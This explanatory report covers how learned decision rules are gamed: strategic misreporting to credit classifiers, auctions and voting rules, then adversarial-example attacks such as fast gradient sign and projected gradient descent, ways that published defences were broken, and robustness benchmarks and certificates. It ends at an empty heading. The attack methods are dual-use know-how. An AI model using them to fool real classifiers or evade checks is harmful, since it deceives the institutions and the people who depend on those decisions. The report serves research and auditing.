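# How learned decision rules can be gamed: adversarial examples, performative prediction, and learned voting and allocation rules

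## What a learned decision rule is and what it means to game one

A learned decision rule is a function fitted to data that turns people's inputs into a decision, such as a label, a winner, an allocation or a price. Lenders use such rules to score applications, advertising platforms use them to set minimum prices, and researchers have trained them to choose winners in simulated elections. People control part of the input when they fill in an application, choose a bid or mark a ballot. Gaming the rule means choosing that input to get the decision one wants, whether or not the input is accurate.

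In machine learning, work on adversarial examples looks for small changes to an input that make a fixed model give a wrong output, and work on performative prediction studies models whose deployment changes the data or outcomes they predict. Economists studied gaming earlier through mechanism design, the theory of rules for people who pursue their own interests, and this report uses much of their vocabulary. Vorobeychik argues in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that strategic classification (learning a classifier when people spend effort or money to change their features and get a better decision) has almost the same mathematical form as evading a spam filter, but that researchers in the two areas have shared few ideas.

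### Three learned rules

*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes a bank that computes a credit score from an applicant's observable features and compares it with a cutoff. An invented version with two features is enough to work with:

score = 0.6 × (years of on-time payments) − 0.05 × (credit utilisation)

Credit utilisation is the percentage of an applicant's card limit that is in use. The bank lends when the score is 1 or more. An applicant with five years of on-time payments who owes $6,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit has a utilisation of 60. Their score is 3 − 3 = 0, so the bank does not lend to them.

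The numbers 0.6 and 0.05 are the model's parameters. A training program set them using records of past borrowers and a loss, a formula that gives a higher number the worse a prediction turns out. Suppose the program converts each score into a probability of repayment and uses the common logarithmic loss. If the model gave a borrower a 90% chance of repaying, that borrower adds about 0.1 to the total loss if they repaid and 2.3 if they defaulted. For each parameter, the program calculates how fast the total loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats, often many thousands of times.

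We can also hold the parameters fixed and use the same calculus to find how fast the score changes as each input increases. Here, the score rises by 0.6 for each extra year and falls by 0.05 for each point of utilisation. These rates make up the gradient with respect to the input, which shows an applicant what to change and in which direction. Anyone can read them off a formula this short. For a network with millions of parameters, the software that trains the network can also compute this gradient, and many methods for finding adversarial examples rely on that.

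An auction network decides who gets each item and what they pay, much as the classifier decides who gets a loan. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) presents one for selling several items to several bidders. In its simplest form, the input is a table of bids, one for each bidder and item. For each item, one part of the network outputs the probability that each bidder gets it and the probability that it stays unsold. Another part outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the expected value of its allocation, calculated from its own bids. There are no correct answers from past auctions to train on, so the loss is the negative of the seller's revenue.

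The voting networks in *Learning to Elect* (Anil and Bao, 2021) have roughly 10 million parameters each. They take every voter's ranking of the candidates as input and output a winner. To define a good winner, Anil and Bao give each voter a utility for each candidate, a number for how much the voter would gain if that candidate won, and choose a measure of social welfare, which summarizes how well an outcome serves everyone. The usual measure is the sum of utilities; another is the utility of the least happy voter. In each round, the training program draws random utilities for an invented electorate, converts them into rankings, finds the candidate with the highest welfare, and adjusts the parameters to make the network more likely to pick that candidate from the rankings alone.

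Rankings don't record how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Suppose one voter assigns candidate A a utility of 0.9 and B 0.1, while two others each assign A 0.4 and B 0.6. A has the higher total utility, 1.7 against 1.3, but the ranked ballots show only that two of the three voters prefer B.

An agent's report is what it submits to one of these rules (features, bids, a ballot). A misreport is a report that differs from the agent's true features, values or preferences.

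### When a false bid pays

Whether a misreport benefits the person making it depends on the rule, as a simple auction without machine learning illustrates. In *Networks and Markets*, Garg considers bids of 10, 15 and 12 for a single item. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid of 15 in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid of 12 in a second-price auction. A winning bidder's utility is its value for the item minus its payment, while a losing bidder pays nothing and has zero utility.

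Suppose all three bid their true values. Under the first-price rule, the winner gains 15 − 15 = 0. A bid just above 12 would still have won and left it with almost 3. That 3 is the bidder's regret, which is the most utility an agent could gain by misreporting while the other reports stay fixed. A real bidder does not know the other bids, so it has to trade a lower price against a lower chance of winning. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, a bid of x wins with probability x/20 and gains (15 − x) × x/20 on average. This average is highest at x = 7.5, half the true value.

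Under the second-price rule, if the bidder whose value is 15 bids 13, it still wins and still pays 12. If it bids 11, it loses the item and the gain of 3 it would have made. The bidder whose value is 12 could win by bidding 16, but it would pay 15 for something worth 12 to it. Misreporting doesn't help whatever the values are, because a bidder's own bid decides whether it wins but doesn't affect the price it pays if it does. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) credits this result to William Vickrey's 1961 work. It also notes that in a first-price auction no bid is best whatever the others do, because the right amount of shading (bidding below value) depends on their strategies. A rule is strategyproof if no agent can ever gain by misreporting, so the second-price auction is strategyproof and the first-price auction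 is not.

The example applies directly to the auction network, which Dütting and colleagues train on values drawn from a known distribution, treating those values as the bids. If revenue were the only objective, the network would do best on these samples by giving each item to the highest bidder and charging the full bid. That is a first-price auction for every item, and real bidders would respond by bidding below their values. Dütting and colleagues therefore also require the average regret to be zero, and an auditor has to test how closely a trained network meets that requirement.

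### The idle card, the repaid debt and next year's data

The refused loan applicant needs a utilisation of 40%. They can open a second card with a $5,000 limit and never use it, which leaves $6,000 of debt on $15,000 of credit, or pay off $2,000, which leaves $4,000 of debt on $10,000 of credit. Either way the score becomes 3 − 2 = 1 and the bank lends. The classifier receives the same input in both cases, although the applicant owes less only after paying off the $2,000.

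In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome being predicted, from improvement, which changes the outcome. Research on strategic classification would usually count the idle card as a misreport, even though nobody has lied, because it treats the features a person had before responding to the rule as the true ones. People can also lie outright. In Vorobeychik's college-admissions example, applicants can invent entries on the self-reported part of the form, or pay for test preparation to raise a score that comes from a third party.

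Whether test preparation is gaming depends on whether the course makes someone a better student or only raises their score. That is a causal question, so the features alone cannot answer it. Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure that links the features to the outcome. Dropping every feature that is only a symptom of the outcome does not avoid this difficulty. They construct a case in which the classifier uses only a symptom and people still improve, because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than changing the symptom alone. They also caution that "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually made from the operator's point of view.

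The distinction affects where the bank should put its cutoff. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) work this out for a single feature in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*. The best cutoff is lowest when nobody responds to it. It is highest when every response is cosmetic, because the bank must then raise it by as much as applicants can profitably raise their feature. When responses also make repayment more likely, the best cutoff lies between the two. Their model assumes that a borrower who acquires new features becomes as good a risk as borrowers who had those features all along. That is plausible for the borrower who repaid debt but not for the one with the card in the drawer, and with only these two features, the model would treat both borrowers as equally good risks.

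Agents can also change the data that the operator uses to fit the next version of the rule. If thousands of applicants open idle cards, next year's records will contain many heavily indebted borrowers with low utilisation, and retraining will probably shrink the weight on that feature, even if nobody intended it. In other settings, agents have a reason to change the data on purpose. *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions* (Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues, 2018) analyses one such setting, in which a seller runs repeated second-price auctions and uses past bids to set the reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell.

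Their model is easiest to follow with a single bidder whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the bidder is truthful, the seller's best reserve price is 1/2, and the bidder buys half the time and gains 1/8 per auction on average. If the bidder instead always bids half its value, the seller mistakes the bids for values, concludes that they are spread between 0 and 1/2, and lowers the reserve to 1/4. The bidder still buys in the same half of cases, but its average gain doubles to 1/4. The sequence of auctions is therefore not strategyproof, even though each auction is strategyproof on its own. Competition weakens the incentive to underbid but doesn't remove it. By Abeille and colleagues' formula, the gain from bidding slightly below value is about five times smaller with ten bidders than with one.

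People who supply the training labels can also game a rule by misreporting them, and the choice of loss can prevent this. Suppose three people report the numbers 2, 5 and 9, the operator fits a single number to them, and each person wants the fit close to their own number. Squared error gives the mean, 5.33, and the third person can move it to exactly 9 by reporting 20. Absolute error gives the median, which is 5 whether the third person reports 9 or 20. Vorobeychik cites the general result that in linear regression with absolute error, no group of agents can gain by jointly misreporting their labels.

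### Why anyone learns a rule

There is little need to learn an auction for a single item, because Roger Myerson characterised the revenue-maximising one in 1981. For several items, no explicit description of the best auction exists for general distributions of values, and theorists have solved only a limited number of cases (Mikami, 2026, *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values*). *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) recently added one, for bidders whose value for each item is one of two numbers. It also proves that once the list of possible values can grow, computing the best strategyproof auction is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems like choosing numbers that add up to a given total), even with one buyer or with two items. Brute force is slow even for small auctions. With two bidders, three items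 and five possible values per item, Dütting and colleagues' linear program took 69 hours, while training a network took just over nine and gave an auction with lower regret.

Voting rules are often learned for speed. The Kemeny rule looks for the ranking of candidates that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. Finding its winner is NP-hard, so exact computation becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. Anil and Bao's best network named the Kemeny winner 94% of the time. But learning a rule does not make it strategyproof. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies. With three or more candidates, any deterministic rule can be manipulated if every candidate has some way to win and no single voter decides the outcome alone. Another reason to learn voting rules is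 the availability of large preference datasets. Developers of language models collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and a model fitted to those judgements works as a voting rule even if nobody intended it to.

Learned mechanisms lack a short written rule that a reader can check. The proof that the second-price auction is strategyproof started from one sentence stating who wins and what the winner pays. Even Liu and colleagues' more intricate two-value auction fits in a paragraph that can be checked line by line. With a trained network, the reader has ten million numbers and the loss used to produce them. An and Du describe this as a shift from closed-form rules with known proofs to functions that designers optimise against a loss. Designers can still build some properties into a network's structure. Anil and Bao's networks choose the same winner whatever order the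 voters are listed in, and Dütting and colleagues' never charge a truthful bidder more than its expected share is worth to it. Strategyproofness is harder to build in, except for restricted families of auction. A good average result on truthful inputs is weak evidence of strategyproofness, because the inputs averaged may not include a profitable misreport.

An auditor of such a rule therefore needs to find out what an agent can gain by gaming it while its parameters are fixed, and what happens once people adapt to the rule and its operator refits it to their behavior.

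## Finding small input changes that fool a classifier

Most of what researchers know about finding inputs that fool a fixed model comes from image classifiers. An image classifier uses the brightness values of an image's pixels to compute a score for each possible label, then outputs the label with the highest score. Images suit this research because anyone can check that an altered photo of a truck still shows a truck, even though mislabeling the photo doesn't get anyone a loan or win them an auction.

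Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified photo that would produce a label they chose. Their program minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the chosen label, adjusting the weight until it found a small change that worked. In one published set, AlexNet labelled every altered photo "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

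Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect on a classifier's accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits nearly unreadable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues also split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. Changes computed against one network, scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, made a network trained on the other half misread 43% of the test digits. Noise of the same size made it misread 2.7%. So an attacker can do some harm to a model without seeing it or its training data.

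### How far an input may move, and what the attacker can see

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a different photo, so researchers restrict the attacker to a perturbation set, which contains every input allowed in place of the original. A maximum-change limit (written ℓ∞) lets each number in the input change by up to ε. A Euclidean limit (ℓ2) caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

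The maximum-change and Euclidean limits allow quite different attacks. CIFAR-10, a standard research set of photos in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so an input is 3,072 numbers. The usual maximum-change limit is 8/255, or eight brightness steps, and the usual Euclidean limit is 0.5. The Euclidean limit lets an attacker change one number by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over two steps each. The maximum-change limit rules out the single large change but lets the attacker change every number by eight steps, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.74.

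An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, so a successful one is stronger evidence that a model is weak. A model that withstands untargeted attacks also withstands targeted ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photo collection with many similar categories, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. A loan applicant's attack is targeted because the applicant wants one particular decision. The next section covers applicants' goals and costs.

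Attackers also differ in what they can see. With full ("white-box") access, they know the network's structure and parameters and can compute its gradient. With query access, they can only submit inputs and see the scores or just the final label. They can then estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes, or train a substitute model and hope that attacks on it also fool the original. Athalye and colleagues think a credible test should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can submit queries.

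### A thousand small nudges

The bank's score in the previous section had two inputs, and moving it required a noticeable change to one of them. With many inputs this is no longer so. Take a linear score with 1,000 inputs, where each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and let the attacker move each input by at most 0.05. To raise the score, they move every input with a positive weight up by 0.05 and every input with a negative weight down by 0.05. Each move adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and together they add

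1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5

This attack can flip any decision whose score is less than 0.5 from the cutoff. If the attacker chose the directions by coin toss instead, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.016. Testing a model on noisy inputs therefore reveals little about how it performs under attack.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy put this argument in general form. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the score by as much as ε × m × n, so the possible shift grows with the number of inputs. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving each pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by its weight's sign raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read digits altered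 that much.

### From one step to many

A neural network has no single weight for each input, but its gradient with respect to the input does the same job close to a given image. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes the gradient of the loss on the correct label and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises that loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

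This method takes one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on the handwritten digits, it made one kind of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

The gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, and after a full-sized step it may point in a different direction. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If the limit is eight brightness levels, a pixel that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

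1. Pick a random starting point inside the perturbation set. Say this value begins at 125.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every value by a small amount, here 2, in the direction that raises the loss. The value goes to 127.
3. Project, meaning pull any value that has left its permitted range back to the edge. Another upward move would take this value to 129, so it stops at 128.
4. Repeat. If the gradient for this pixel changes sign once the others have moved, the value comes back down to 126.

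Under a Euclidean limit, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is within the limit. Since a search can get stuck, attackers often run it from several random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a network that could resist this attack would also resist other attacks of that kind. The conjecture was reasonable given the evidence, but it covers only attacks that have a useful gradient to follow.

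### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the original images. Adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the worst image in each perturbation set. In Mądry and colleagues' notation, θ stands for the parameters, δ for the change, S for the permitted changes and L for the loss:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

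The training program runs one loop inside another. For each batch of images, the inner loop holds the parameters fixed and uses projected gradient descent to find changes to the images that raise the loss. The outer loop then holds the altered images and their correct labels fixed and moves the parameters a small step to lower the loss on those images. For the next batch, the inner loop searches for new changes using the updated parameters.

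It isn't obvious that this works, because a step that helps against the current worst image could make the classifier more vulnerable to another. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient computed at the worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, because they aren't smooth everywhere and the inner loop finds the worst input only approximately. In the experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

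Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of original images and one-step adversarial examples. Its error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on such examples and from 0.94% to 0.84% on ordinary digits. Training on images with random noise instead left the error rate on adversarial examples at 86% or more. But they measured the improvement against the same one-step attack they had used in training. When Mądry and colleagues later trained networks on one-step examples with a large ε, the networks fitted the narrow set of changes that this attack produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

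Training against the many-step attack worked better. On handwritten digits, where the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 98.8% of the original images correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10. A network classified 95.2% of unaltered photos correctly with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels. Small networks trained against the strong attack output the same label for every image, although the same networks learned the task with ordinary training.

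The inner loop also requires a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

### Why adversarial examples exist

When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the gradient-sign direction, they found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, as one would expect if the network behaves roughly like a linear model. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' guess that adversarial examples sit in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, as rational numbers are among the reals. The linear account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same task would resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a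 simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a model that responds only to inputs near certain stored points.

Taken literally, the linear account is wrong, because many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its one-step adversarial example lie in different regions, and that a line in the attack direction crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. These results are consistent with a looser version, in which the slopes change from region to region but mostly agree in sign. A one-step attack could hardly work so well otherwise. Even so, linearity only explains how small effects add up, not why training gives weight to patterns that people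 can't see.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the patterns that attackers exploit predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value times the label is positive on average, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, even one that is not robustly useful.

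"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether a network can learn to classify ordinary photos from fragile features alone. In the main experiment, a photo of, say, a dog is altered slightly until a standard network labels it "cat", then added to a new training set under "cat", though a person would still see a dog. A new network is trained only on such photos and tested on unaltered ones. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photos correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

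A second version of the experiment checks whether the new network learned from faint traces of visible cat-like features left by the alterations. Each class always receives the same wrong label, so that all dogs become "cats", for example. A network that learned from visible features would then call real dogs cats and fail the test, but the new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

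Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training photos to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on those photos produced a network with substantial resistance to attack. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the data, and changing the data, not just the training method, can reduce it.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features don't account for every case. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a new network to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of parameters. Retraining from a new random start may well remove a bug, but the new network will probably find the same fragile features in the same data.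 Credit utilisation in the bank's score is much like a fragile feature, because it helped to predict repayment among past borrowers, yet an idle card changes it without changing the debt. Since fragile features help make the model accurate, high accuracy on past data doesn't show that the model is hard to fool.

### Defences that only stopped the test

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly when an attacker may replace each one with anything in its perturbation set. Researchers can't try every replacement, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. For example, Mądry and colleagues' digit network scored 95.6% against the one-step attack, 93.2% against a single run of 40 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with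 20 restarts.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker with full access, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences looked stronger than they were because they damaged the gradient that the attack needed without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits that each defence's designers had set.

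One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and an attacker can't use it to choose a change. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unaltered but computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50% to zero. For a version that also used adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained that version against their own weak attack, and it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

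Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The classifier was still 32.8% accurate under the strongest attack its designers tried, and they wrote that attacking a larger range of the transformations would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random samples of the transformations.

They also listed warning signs of a broken gradient:

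- a one-step attack beats a many-step attack
- an attack with only query access beats one with full access
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed
- raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate

A defence that shows any of these signs should be tested with a better attack. The list is less useful for ruling out a broken gradient, though many researchers began to use it that way. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still have a broken gradient.

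By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence reported an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with that defence in mind. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen recent defences it examined, most of them already tested in this way, using only well-known techniques. One defence kept the k largest outputs of each network layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image changed which outputs were kept and made the loss jump. Its designers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

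Another of the thirteen defenses was meant to detect adversarial examples by checking whether adding noise to the input shifted the model's scores unusually. It looked effective because the standard attacks produce images that are either very close to a decision boundary or classified with abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photo from another class. When they also made the altered images stable under noise, the detector caught none of them, compared with a reported detection rate of 71.4%.

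Such attacks needn't take long. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents one that took two and a half hours from first looking at the code, and describes this as typical. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report how much effort went into the search and whether anyone adapted it to the rule being tested. The same holds for searches for profitable false bids or ballots, where a weak search will understate regret.

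### Standard tests and the best results so far

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into one package, AutoAttack, with no settings for the user to adjust, so that results are comparable. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth uses only queries, so it works even when the gradient is broken. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. For example, if one attack fools the classifier on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30, robust accuracy is 40% under both attacks together, compared with 70% under either alone.

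The two gradient attacks use different losses because the common logarithmic loss can make an attack fail. If a network assigns the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack stalls. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any decisions, so a network can look robust just because its scores are large. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another, which cancels the constant.

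Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated attack can replace one designed for the specific defence.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 adversarially trained models with the best ordinary classifiers on the same data:

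| Data and limit | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum change 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, maximum change 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the maximum-change limit classifies 75.28% of photos correctly under attack. It classifies 93.6% of clean photos correctly, six points below the best ordinary classifier. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model managed 45.8% under a somewhat weaker attack. Progress has slowed. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's July 2026 survey date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model first, at 74% under attack.

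Part of the clean-accuracy gap comes from older or smaller networks rather than from adversarial training. When Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap under the maximum-change limit shrank from 12 to 7.6 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close the remaining gap. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial training data, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end AI chips.

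They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy under this attack would also be about 90%, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fits its original label. Changes of at most eight brightness steps can sometimes turn a horse in a tiny photo into something people don't call a horse. The human study was small, so 90% is a rough figure. But the result means that the perturbation set includes some changes that alter the right answer, and a classifier that changes its label in those cases isn't making a mistake.

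### What a robustness certificate proves

A successful attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change in the perturbation set can alter a particular decision. For the linear score with 1,000 inputs, no permitted change moves the score by more than 0.5, so no attack within the limit, known or unknown, can alter a decision with a margin of 0.6.

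In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues outlined one way to find a size below which no input change can flip a neural network's label. For each layer, they compute an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The product of these bounds, K, is an upper bound for the whole network. If the top label's score leads the runner-up's by m, then no change with a Euclidean length below m ÷ (1.41 × K) can flip the label.

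However, K is usually enormous. The limits listed for AlexNet's eight main layers multiply to about 800,000, so a lead of 10 would certify only changes shorter than 0.00001. When K is large, this method can't rule out an adversarial example, but there may not be one, since the layers may never all stretch the same change by the maximum amount. Tighter methods follow the network's calculations more closely, and integer programming can give an exact answer for small networks.

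Randomized smoothing protects a classifier against small input changes without analysing the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common label. A small change to the input barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. The larger the majority, the larger the change that is guaranteed not to alter the output. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this guarantee typically covers only changes smaller than those people fail to notice, and that classifying so many copies is slow.

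A certificate also covers only the perturbations its author chose to include. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 photos lets each value change by about 3% of its range, whereas the idle card changed the loan applicant's utilisation by a fifth of its range and cost them almost nothing.

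## Specifying what the agent wants and what a change costs

Limiting the size of a change models an attacker who gains from errors and can make small changes at no cost. A loan applicant, by contrast, will change a feature only if the loan is worth more than the change costs. An auditor therefore starts by writing a threat model, a statement of what the agent wants, what it knows, what it can change and what each change costs. Most of the theory needed to write one comes from strategic classification.

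### The institution moves first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled spam filtering as a Stackelberg competition, in which the email provider commits to a filter and spammers, who can probe it, then rewrite their messages. They thought many earlier models were too pessimistic in assuming that the provider loses whatever the spammer gains, because a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details isn't trying to make the filter as inaccurate as possible. In their model, the spammer weighs a lower spam score against how much the message has to change.

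Much later work uses the version by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. They start from the finding that the number of books in a family's home predicts a child's success at school. If schools used that number for admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books. In the model, the institution publishes a rule f, and a person with true features x submits the report y that maximises

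f(y) − c(x, y)

The best response for a person with features x is to report the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is what the decision is worth to the person and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. The institution knows the costs, predicts the responses, and chooses the rule that will be most accurate once everyone has responded. Hardt and colleagues treat every change as cosmetic.

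Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 1. Their honest scores are spread evenly over that range, and only those with an honest score of 0.6 or more would repay. A loan is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising a score costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise their score by more than 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. If the bank sets its cutoff at 0.6, the fifth of applicants with honest scores between 0.4 and 0.6 will raise their scores to 0.6 and get loans they won't repay.

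A bank that foresees this sets the cutoff at 0.8 instead. An applicant with an honest score of 0.6 can just afford to reach it, but one with 0.59 would have to spend 1.05 to get a loan worth 1, and doesn't try. The bank again lends to exactly the people who would repay.

The same method works with many features if costs have a form that Hardt and colleagues call separable. In the simplest case, every report has a price, and moving to a more expensive report costs the difference. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Anyone who games the rule then chooses the cheapest report it accepts. The institution can therefore replace any rule with a cutoff on price without changing who gets in, so it only needs to search for one number. Hardt and colleagues prove that a search on a moderate sample of past cases comes close to the best possible accuracy. For general costs,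 closely approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, even when the institution knows everyone's true label.

Separable costs are a strong assumption. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* that, under this assumption, moving between any two reports is free in at least one direction. If one student averages 80 in maths and 95 in literature, and another averages 95 in maths and 80 in literature, at least one of them could pass for the other at no cost.

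Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They guessed that removing a link would lose a spammer revenue and that adding words would cost almost nothing, then simulated spammers whose costs differed from these guesses. Their classifier still beat a standard linear one as long as the spammers did at least a little gaming. This shows some tolerance for wrong costs, but the simulated spammers always chose their best response, which real ones may not do.

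### Who pays for a stricter cutoff

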